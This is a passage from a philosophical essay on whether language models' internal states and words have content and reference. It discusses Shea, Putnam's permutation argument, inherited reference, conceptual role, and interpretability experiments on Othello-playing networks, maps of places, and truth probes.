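The deployment view also changes the result of Shea's test. If success means accurate answers rather than low loss or high ratings, a state's correlation with truth explains success directly, while its correlation with what people say explains it only if we also assume that people mostly say true things. So a state that is active for most true statements might represent truth after all.

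But the deployment view makes it rather easy for a state to count as tracking truth. Suppose training shaped a state entirely around what people tend to assert. A company then deploys the model to answer factual questions, and the state helps because what people assert is mostly true. The deployment view seems to imply that the state now has the function of tracking truth, although nothing inside the model has changed. That may be right about the company's product, but it gives little reason to say that the model itself distinguishes what is true from what people say.

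The deployment view is hardest to defend when one model has two uses. Suppose that a polling firm uses the same model as the company that wants facts, but uses it to predict how the public will answer survey questions. When a popular myth activates the state, the deployment view implies that the same activation misrepresents the world for the company and correctly represents public opinion for the polling firm. On the etiological view, the state has the same content in both settings, though the view leaves open which of the four contents that is.

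A defender could accept that content depends on use, just as a stone can be a paperweight on one desk and a doorstop in another room. But designers, deployers and users can have different purposes for the same system at once, and the definition counts them all. A novelist who uses a company's fact-answering chatbot to invent plausible falsehoods gives it a second function. Anyone using a lie detector on the chatbot would then need to know whose purpose counts before they could tell whether a state was in error.

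On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Because they don't depend on history or intentions, a trained model and its lucky twin would both meet them, which matches how researchers study models.

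Yetman reaches this result partly by setting weaker conditions for representation. He doesn't require that a state be able to misrepresent, because he thinks the same representation can produce reliable success or reliable failure depending on how the system uses it. For example, someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, but will reliably get lost. He also stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. His conditions can therefore support the claim that a model works by using representations, but they don't determine whether a state that responds to a myth misrepresents anything.

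## From tracking a condition to naming things and stating truths

Suppose one of these theories of content works, and a system's internal state tracks whether it is raining in Paris. The state is correct when it is raining there and mistaken when it is not. But the same could be true of a lamp that engineers have wired to a rain gauge in Paris, and no part of the lamp refers to Paris. The lamp can't indicate that it is snowing in Paris, or raining in Rome, unless somebody builds another lamp. A person who thinks it is raining in Paris can think those things too, because her thought has parts she can reuse in other thoughts. Shea deliberately sets thoughts of this kind aside, so his theory does not explain how their parts refer.

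### What a statement has that a lamp lacks

Philosophers of language usually explain the truth conditions of simple statements with rules like these:

1. A name contributes an object, as "Paris" contributes the city.
2. A predicate contributes a condition that objects can meet, as "is in France" contributes the condition of being in France.
3. A name joined to a predicate makes a statement that is true if and only if the object meets the condition.
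4. Adding "not" makes a statement that is true if and only if the original is false.

With 100 names and 50 predicates, these rules give truth conditions to 5,000 simple statements and their 5,000 negations, including ones nobody has written. A theory that gave each statement its own correlation would need 10,000 correlations and would not explain how anyone understands a new combination.

Negation shows most clearly that correlations with particular conditions are not enough. No particular condition of the world corresponds to "not", since facts of every kind can make a negated statement true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. A researcher who had found only these two concepts couldn't tell whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill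 humans". Chalmers wants researchers to look for whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them, such as belief or desire, an approach he calls propositional interpretability.

The way the parts are grouped matters too. A passage in which Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France activates the same four concepts as one in which Greg lives in France and Maria lives in Italy. Chalmers describes a method that Feng and colleagues (2024) developed to recover the grouping. One probe picks out the names in a passage and another picks out the countries. A "binding probe" then determines which name goes with which country. This probe relies on an earlier finding that when a model binds two items, their activations share values in a particular part of activation space. The method combines these results into a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

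This is good evidence that a language model has something like the rule for joining names to predicates, because the researchers did not need a separate probe for every statement. But they chose the kinds of name and the relation in advance, and Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented. A model could also correctly link Greg to Italy without anything determining which country its internal state for "Italy" refers to.

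An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a less encouraging result. They found that certain activations in a middle layer mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. However, Chalmers reports that the input "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "The Eiffel Tower". If the model had a state with one part for the tower, another for the city and a relation between them, we would expect the edit to work from both ends. It may only have changed a one-way link from the tower to the city. (People also recall some facts more easily in one direction than the other, so the failure is not conclusive.)

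### Conditions that never vary

An internal state can correlate with rain in Paris because it rains there only some of the time. But Paris was in France the whole time people were writing nearly all of a model's training text. If a condition X always holds, Pr(X | R) = 1 for every state R, even one unrelated to X. If X never holds, as with the existence of Atlantis, Pr(X | R) = 0 for every R, and Pr(R | X) is undefined. So no internal state can correlate with Paris being in France, or with 17 being prime.

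A truth direction is a correlation across many statements, and researchers need to know what those statements mean before they can find it. So the direction can't explain what makes "Paris is in France" a statement about Paris, and a model that represents this statement as true needs another state to represent what the statement means.

Combining parts helps with some of these cases. Nothing has ever correlated with Paris being in Australia, but a system can build that content from parts it uses in other thoughts. Combination can also distinguish conditions that always hold together. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so no correlation distinguishes the two properties, but a state with a part for "side" differs from a state with a part for "angle". Correlations would still have to fix what the parts refer to, though, and some parts have nothing to correlate with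 either. "Phlogiston", for example, names a substance that chemists once believed in but that doesn't exist.

### Putnam's argument with two cities

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the truth conditions of whole statements don't determine what their parts refer to. If he is right, we could know the truth conditions of every statement that contains "Paris" and still be unable to tell from them what "Paris" refers to.

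Let "Paris" refer to Rome and "Rome" refer to Paris, and leave every other name alone. On its own, this change would make "Paris is in France" false. So change the predicate too, and let "is in France" apply to a thing if and only if:

- the thing is Rome, and Paris is in France; or
- the thing is Paris, and Rome is in France; or
- the thing is neither city, and it is in France.

As things are, the new predicate applies to Rome, Lyon and Marseille, but not to Paris. "Paris is in France" now means that Rome meets this condition, which it does exactly when Paris is in France. The sentence therefore has the same truth value as before in every possible circumstance. If France had lost Paris to a neighbour, for example, it would have been false on both readings. Relations such as "is north of" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

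| Statement | What it says on the new reading | When that is true |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Rome meets the new condition | When Paris is in France |
| Rome is in France | Paris meets the new condition | When Rome is in France |
| Lyon is not in France | Lyon does not meet the new condition | When Lyon is not in France |
| Paris is north of Rome | Rome stands in the new relation to Paris | When Paris is north of Rome |

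To put this generally, let π be the swap, so that π(Paris) = Rome, π(Rome) = Paris, and π(x) = x for everything else. Suppose a name originally refers to an object *a*, and a predicate originally applies to the things in a set *E*. On the new reading, the name refers to π(*a*) and the predicate applies to the set π(*E*), which we get by swapping the members of *E*. Because π never sends two things to the same place,

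*a* is in *E* if and only if π(*a*) is in π(*E*).

Sentences with negation, "all" or "some" also keep their truth values, since the swap leaves nothing out and adds nothing. Any other reshuffling works too. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten names with ten cities, and we can adjust the predicates to fit each one.

So correlations with whole statements do not fix what their parts refer to. Probabilities such as Pr(X | R) depend only on when X holds, which is the same on all of these readings. More data would not help, and neither would steering, as long as the results concern only which whole statements the model treats as true.

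### Causes and natural properties

The obvious reply is that Paris, not Rome, causes people to use the name "Paris". If reference requires the right cause for each part, the swap fails. Putnam objected that "causes" is just another word we could reinterpret along with the rest. David Lewis answered that the name must actually stand in the causal relation to its object, whatever anyone's words mean. It is not enough for a sentence about causes to come out true. Lewis's answer seems right, because a theory of reference is about the world and not just about which sentences to accept.

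The causal constraint also seems to rule out the swap for activations. Researchers can find a pattern that is active when a text mentions Paris but not when it mentions Rome, and most of those texts trace back to Paris. It is harder to say what the pattern correlates with, because Paris is an object and not a condition, so it can't hold at some times and fail to hold at others, as rain can. The pattern can correlate only with some condition that involves Paris, and for a model trained on text, the obvious one is that the text is about Paris. But this condition already depends on what the writers' words refer to. We can take human language for granted when we explain a machine, but then we are saying that the model inherits reference, not that correlation creates it. The pattern may also correlate at least as well with the token "Paris", which is the distality problem again.

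Causal constraints also have trouble with things that always occur together. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Whenever people used the word near H2O, oxygen was there too, so the word's history leads back to both. Ostertag relies on Peter Lipton's principle that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, we must cite a difference between them. XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Putnam's imaginary planet, had no part in the word's history, so that history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

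Lewis's own solution to Putnam's problem was to prefer natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. Being in France is not a basic property of nature, but it is much more natural than the three-part condition above. On this view, when the rest of the evidence fits both candidates, the more natural one is the referent.

We cannot tell from activations alone which candidate is more natural. Suppose a probe for "is in France" gives each city a score, and a score above zero counts as a yes. The activations for "Paris" score 2.1 and those for "Rome" score −1.7. On the usual reading, the model represents Paris as being in France, while on the permuted reading, it represents Rome as meeting the odd condition. The scores and the probe's accuracy are the same on both readings.

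Activations can help if we already accept the preference. Suppose the patterns for Paris and Lyon are closest together in activation space, those for Lyon and Rome are further apart, and those for Paris and Rome are furthest apart. The real distances are about 390, 750 and 1,100 kilometres. If gaps between the patterns stand for distances on the ground, the usual assignment fits, but the swap does not, because the smallest gap would then stand for 750 kilometres and the middle one for 390. Someone could defend the swap by saying that the gaps stand for a less natural relation than distance. This result counts against the swap only if we think such relations are poor candidates for content.

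This preference is less useful for choosing between H2O and oxygen, since both are natural kinds and oxygen, as an element, is arguably the more natural. It could also mislead researchers about AI systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might track categories that no person has named, and researchers who favour properties we find natural could miss them.

### Inheriting reference from other people's words

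A language model's words have a history of use by people who already refer to things with them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in sand with Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article. Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved the result, even though Luke knows nothing that would distinguish the two men. His use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas the ants' marks have no such history.

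Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words may be more like Luke's than like the ants'. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, and whether it must intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does.

Ostertag thinks this route is much harder than it looks. In Kripke's account, each speaker intends to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and Ostertag takes this intention to be essential. He also considers whether deference to experts could solve the problem about oxygen, with "water" perhaps referring to H2O because chemists use the word only for pure samples of it. But chemists also use the word for drinking water, and even in their scientific work, what counts as water varies with the experiment. We cannot tell from history alone which of their uses to defer to.

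The oxygen example is a good objection to the claim that history alone determines reference, but a weaker objection to the claim that reference can be inherited. When Luke picks up the word "water" from other people, he does not have to supply again whatever makes it refer to H2O, and perhaps a model doesn't either. The objection about intentions is more serious. But Ostertag himself accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' outputs from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference.

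In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to answer the objection while assuming that language models have no mental states. Kripke introduced the intention to deal with cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Koch argues that a speaker needs a positive intention at most when first picking up a name, and afterwards only needs not to form a contrary one. Even at the start, a person's intention matters only because it ensures continuity with earlier use. Koch says training does this for language models, because developers build them to use words as their training texts do.

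Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words just as the people who wrote their training texts did. A person may call a ball red because she can see it, which a model trained on text can't do. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows only that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili noun followed by a verb can utter the sentence, and the words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settles into the same shape contains no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that the words they produce have their usual meanings, including words such as "not" and "every", which Koch's argument about names and kinds of thing does not cover.

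The Swahili sentence has a truth condition even though nothing in the speaker's mind represents a barking dog. A language model could likewise produce sentences that have truth conditions even though nothing inside it represents what they describe.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that a language model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model anything like meaningful thoughts, since a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing would probably predict the next token just as well. Gareth Evans distinguished between producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named object directly, and consumers, who rely on information that others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language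 models can also use names, but only as consumers.

Most of these accounts therefore assign reference to printed words and not to activations. Koch mentions one version that comes closer to the model's internal states. Evans and Michael Devitt hold that a name refers to the main causal source of the information or thoughts that a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that a language model's equivalent of this information is its stored statistics about which words surround the name. He uses this to explain what the model's words refer to, but the idea could be extended to the statistics themselves. If a pattern of activations draws on statistics that come mainly from texts about Paris, perhaps the pattern refers to Paris too.

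This extension would supplement correlation. The pattern would still depend on statistics, and the history of the texts would determine which city they concern. "Paris" also names a city in Texas, so the model would need to distinguish the two uses. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that BERT, an early language model, does something like this, with its activations for an ambiguous word forming separate clusters for the different senses. But even if this gives the model a part that refers to Paris, it does not supply a predicate or a rule for combining the two.

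### Interpreting the whole system

A different approach is to assign contents to the whole system at once. Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson had earlier posed a similar problem in which the interpreter could use only behaviour. Chalmers proposes a version for AI systems in which the evidence includes a model's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which another program would keep a running list of what the system judges to be true, what it is trying to achieve, and so on.

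This approach supplements correlation. Chalmers points out that many theories of content appeal both to what a state carries information about and to how the system uses it. An interpreter can combine the two and look for contents that make sense of the system as a whole. The approach can apply to internal states as well as printed words. However, Chalmers says we have nothing close to a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a system which attitudes. Until we have one, we can't learn from a thought log what makes its entries correct.

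Davidson accepted that interpretation could leave open what the parts of a sentence refer to, as long as the truth conditions of whole sentences stayed the same. On his view, Putnam's argument is not an objection, because the parts matter only for what they contribute to the whole. This would be acceptable for a lie detector that only has to detect whether a model represents a given statement as false, but it would not support the claim that a particular direction in activation space refers to Paris and not to Rome.

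Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald use interpretation to explain a kind of reference that a model can't inherit. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they first defend the idea that a model is like a library, which passes on meaning that people have created. Even a sentence that nobody has written before can get its meaning from earlier human texts. But models can also coin new names for new things. Suppose a model finds a fault in someone's program, names it "the Tuesday ghost" and keeps using the name correctly. The model can't inherit the name's reference from earlier use, because nobody has used the name for that fault before.

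Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to the fault. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious. A defender of inheritance could reply that the model introduced the name with a description, such as "the fault that appears on Tuesdays", whose words already had meanings. Koch allows that models could introduce names this way. But a description fixes a name's reference only if someone stipulates that it does, and stipulating looks like an intentional act.

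Even if interpretationism is right about this case, it gives content to the system's attitudes without identifying which activations carry that content. We could have good reason to say that the model intends to refer to the fault without knowing which of its activations, if any, refers to it.

### Conceptual role

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that content can come from the relations between internal states. They suggest that a concept's meaning depends on its conceptual role, or how it interacts with other concepts, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. To find out whether a model does, we would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because we can't tell from its architecture, training data and objective alone.

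Conceptual role theory is directly about internal states. It works best for words that correlation handles poorly, and it can replace correlation for them. "Not" has no matching condition in the world, but it does have a role, since accepting a statement commits someone to rejecting its negation. "Phlogiston" and "Atlantis" both refer to nothing, but people draw different conclusions from them. Chalmers likewise thinks that theories based on use handle abstract concepts such as addition and democracy better than theories based on information do.

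Conceptual role has the same problem with names as with whole statements. On the permuted reading, "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" still imply "Paris is in Europe", as long as we adjust every predicate in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen make a related point about Putnam's imaginary planet, whose inhabitants draw the same inferences with "water" as we do but refer to a different substance, XYZ. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they defend meaning without reference. But whether a statement about Paris is true depends on facts about Paris, so conceptual role alone does not give it a truth condition.

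Chalmers favours combining the two approaches, with something like information playing the main role in perception and inference playing the main role in thought. This is promising for animals and people, whose perceptions connect their other concepts to the world. But the closest thing to perception in a model trained only on text is reading tokens. On this theory, the model's network of concepts might therefore be connected to words rather than to things such as cities, unless it also inherits what those words refer to.

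### The case for no meaning at all

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that even a model's printed words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. It also rejects the idea that conceptual role or deference to a community could replace these intentions.

Green's account conflicts with the first premise, because a phatic act requires sensitivity to grammar but no intention to communicate anything. But the person who utters the Swahili sentence presumably intends to utter a sentence of Swahili. A supporter of the premise could say that this modest intention gives the words their meaning, and that a language model lacks even this intention. So the example does not settle whether sensitivity to grammar alone is enough.

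The argument also leaves open whether a model's internal states have content. A frog has no intention to communicate, but on most of the theories in earlier sections one of its visual states still represents something. A model's activations could likewise have content even if its printed words had none. Evidence that the model's internal states amounted to intentions would count against the second premise.

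## Experiments on models whose subject matter is known

Nobody can list every way a language model's output ought to change if Paris were in Italy, but such a list is easy to make for a board game. An Othello board has 64 tiles, each of which is empty or holds a black or white disc. A short program can work out the position from the moves played, and the legal moves from the position. A researcher can therefore compare a network's internal states with its entire subject matter. She can also edit the state that seems to represent one tile, and calculate beforehand how the network's output should change.

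### An Othello board inside a network

Othello players take turns placing discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves. (Coelho Mollo and Millière use this experiment in their argument about pretraining.) The model had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each tile not covered by the four starting discs. Nothing in its input indicated that the words stood for places, or that C4 is next to B4.

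Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because they trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%. A version trained on championship games, a much smaller set of about 140,000, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

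They then trained probes to read the state of each tile from the activations. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of tiles wrong in every layer. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so most of its success on the trained network must have depended on what the network had learned, rather than on the probe computing the board from traces of the moves.

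To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for a single tile. Later layers partly undid the change, so they repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves among the predictions and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors. Its predictions without the edit, compared with the same altered boards, averaged 2.68.

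Another 1,000 altered boards could not arise in any legal game. On these, the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is a harder test, because a network that had merely stored which moves tend to follow which sequences of moves would have no stored sequence leading to these boards.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found a simpler description of its states. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

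| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels "mine or yours" and "black or white" carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. The discs labelled "mine" are the black ones on Black's turn and the white ones on White's turn. Yet a linear probe can recover one pair of labels and not the other.

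A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Let *r* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black exactly when *t* × *r* = +1. Suppose the activations hold *t* and *r* along separate directions. A linear probe computes

*w*₁*t* + *w*₂*r* + *b*

and answers "black" if the result is positive. A disc is black when *t* and *r* are both +1 or both −1, so we need *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0. Adding these gives *b* > 0. The two cases in which the disc is white give *b* < 0 in the same way. No weights can satisfy both, whereas a nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *t* by *r*. The 75% in the table is about what we would expect from a probe that recognises empty tiles and guesses the colours of the rest, since roughly half the tiles are empty over a whole game.

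The error rates from editing the network's states don't help decide whether "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" fit those states better. Nanda and colleagues' edits led to 0.10 errors on average, and edits based on the nonlinear black-or-white probe led to 0.12. Turning a white disc black on Black's turn also turns it from "yours" to "mine", so both pairs of labels predict the same new moves.

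Nanda and colleagues based their case partly on the success of the linear probe and partly on how the network computes the board. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, draw only on moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. These heads therefore switch between odd and even moves every turn.

The form of Nanda and colleagues' edit may be even better evidence. They add a fixed vector for each tile, whichever player is about to move, whereas Li and colleagues' method calculates a new adjustment for each position. If the vector stood for "black", adding it on White's turn should make the network treat the disc as one that White can trap. If it stands for "mine", the network should treat the disc as White's own. The low error rate fits "mine", provided that the test positions include both players'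 turns, as they presumably do.

For a single direction in activation space, "mine" and "black" predict different behaviour, and the correlations and the edits both favour "mine". Over a whole game, the direction matches "mine" almost perfectly and "black" hardly at all. But if we take the vehicle to be the direction together with whatever records whose turn it is, the combination matches "black" just as well. To choose "mine", we need a reason to treat the direction alone as the vehicle. One good reason is that later layers can extract the information in a direction with a simple weighted sum. Another is that a single rule about trapping "your" discs gives the legal moves for both players.

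Nanda and colleagues are cautious about this kind of reasoning. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

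Later studies have mostly confirmed that networks trained on Othello moves carry information about the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a separately trained network with the same "mine or yours" structure, which a linear probe could read even when the network had only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a quirk of one network. It doesn't help us decide which content the models' internal states have, though, because all seven learned from the same kind of data and could share whichever content training on that data tends to produce.

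### Maps of places and dates

Researchers also know the locations of cities, a messier subject than Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the positions of places it had not trained on. It did much worse on places within New York City (36%), many of which are obscure. Another probe accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

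Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has a separate feature for being in each country and nothing that represents position. A probe could learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre during its own training and place every city at its country's centre. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than the city itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16%, still far better than the 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance.

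They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something map-like. A set of features for larger and smaller regions could produce the same result. They also found individual neurons that respond to location or date, and no probe helped create these neurons.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take the clear organisation of these maps to suggest that the representations go beyond mere statistical associations. That organisation does not clearly distinguish the two, because statistical associations can also have the structure of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough relative positions from which place names occur together, although only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. They also cite Louwerse and Benesh (2012), who did something similar for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the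 Rings*. Middle-earth has no real location, so that structure must have come from the book.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use such maps. In their main test, they gave GPT-Neo the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of" and edited its activations for the city's name. Editing them so that the position a probe read from them was closer to the city's true position raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about one more correct answer in 550. Editing them in the opposite direction reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

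Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best, which may be right. The large loss is harder to interpret because they repeated the edit 80 times, each time increasing the probe's error. This could have pushed the activations well outside their normal range and damaged much more than the map. Random noise did no harm in a related experiment, so the direction of the edit matters, but the edit may still have damaged more than information about location.

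In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, then gave the edited activations to a separate classifier that they had trained to name countries. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. We would expect this pattern if position had some influence on the scores. The effect is much weaker than in the Othello experiment, where editing one tile usually produced the whole new set of legal moves.

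### When a matching structure is about the world

As with the rat's place cells, relations among internal states can mirror relations among things in the world. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence, and some think it can help give the states their content. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* starts from the point that such matches are too common to be enough for content. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance, but the brain would not represent the asteroids.

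Like many others who defend this approach, Williams adds that the system must exploit the correspondence. He divides this into two requirements, one of which is that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states. For example, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match some ordering in the world, but this match would not meet the requirement because nothing in the brain responds to the shades.

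Editing a single state doesn't show that the relations between states matter, so it doesn't test for this kind of sensitivity. Williams's best evidence is an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2024). They found that a language model, when asked for the capital of Poland, adds a vector to its activations, which moves it from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to name China moved it towards "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

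The other requirement is that the system must succeed at its task because the structures match. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". Continuing to output "Warsaw" would then be a success for a model whose task is to predict text, but a failure for one whose task is to answer factual questions. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he uses a model's training history to decide which task it has, and he assigns the factual task only to models fine-tuned for accuracy.

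But even a model that only predicts text might use real geography along the way. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the actual capital and then adjust its answer to fit the writer. So the system's overall task does not determine what an intermediate state represents.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits its correspondence with the world. In ordinary text, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that their structure better fits the real pairs of countries and capitals, then separately adjust them to fit the statistics of the text. If the first change improves the model's performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits the correspondence. Chen and colleagues' study falls short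 of this because they tested only the match with real locations. They also scored the model's answers by whether they were true, although it had only learned to predict text. Williams thinks they should have scored the answers by whether they were probable continuations.

This design is good at separating capitals from word counts, but it would be worse at separating capitals from which cities people believe are capitals, because well-informed writers say that Canberra is the capital even if they mention Sydney more often. The researchers would need facts that most writers get wrong to do that.

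### The board or the legal moves

A successful edit to a network's internal state shows that later parts of the network use that state. It can help us decide between two contents for the state only if they lead us to expect different outputs. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude that the feature is more than a passive correlate, and this seems right. But we would expect the same output if the feature stood for the way people talk about the bridge rather than for the bridge itself.

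The Othello experiments similarly leave open whether the network's states represent the board or only which moves can legally follow a given string of moves. The evidence does not fit a simple version of the second idea, in which the network has just a list of the currently legal moves. Each tile has its own directions in activation space, and when researchers edit the activations along one tile's directions, the predicted moves change as the rules require, even on boards that no game could reach.

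However, the network may not keep track of the whole board equally well. In an experiment reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model that had learned from a million games to output the true board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still gave the correct legal moves. The researchers suggest that the model tends to group different boards that allow the same next moves. This doesn't contradict the earlier probe results, because the probes tested whether information about each tile was present, while the new experiment tested what the model relied on when it learned something new.

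Nanda and colleagues found signs of the same thing late in games. From about the thirtieth move, their network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, even when they checked only the tiles that made those moves legal. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of games. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use the board along with some simpler method.

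In some positions, part of the board has no effect on the legal moves. For example, a disc whose row, column and diagonals are all full can never change colour again or help to make a move legal, because every move starts from an empty tile and traps discs along a straight line. (Its colour affects the final score, but a network trained on random games doesn't have to predict that.) Suppose the network's state for this tile corresponds to "mine" when the disc is the opponent's. The state is wrong if it represents the board, but not if it represents only how the tile affects the legal moves, because the tile no longer affects them.

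Scoring an edit by legal moves can't settle whether the direction represents the board or something narrower, since the legal moves are the same either way. Shea's theory gives some support to the board reading. The same direction stands for the tile throughout the game, and earlier in the game its match with the disc's owner helped explain why the network's predictions were legal. A defender of the narrower content could reply that the owner mattered then only because it affected which moves were legal.

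Even if the states represent the board, the board is a rather thin subject matter. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there were no physical discs for the network's states to refer to. An Othello position is also little more than what the rules allow players to do next, so there are few cases where the two contents differ. There are many more with Paris, because the city has a location, a history and millions of inhabitants whether or not anyone writes about them accurately.

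## Tests of whether "truth" probes track truth

A short program can compute an Othello position, but no program can compute every fact that a language model's text concerns. Researchers can instead write statements they already know to be true or false, run them through a model and train a probe to separate the two. If the probe scores well, something in the activations correlates with truth on those statements. But as in the invented example of 1,000 statements, a "truth" probe might respond to what people widely assert, to whether the words in a sentence usually go together, or to whether the model is about to answer "yes". A study can rule out one of these alternatives only if its statements include cases where the alternative doesn't match truth.

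### The first truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell claimed that a language model's internal state shows when the model is lying. According to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), they collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, about half of them true. They ran each statement through a model from Facebook and trained a small neural network to turn the activations into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about the test topic. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their probes correctly classified 69% to 97% of the statements, depending on the topic and the layer.

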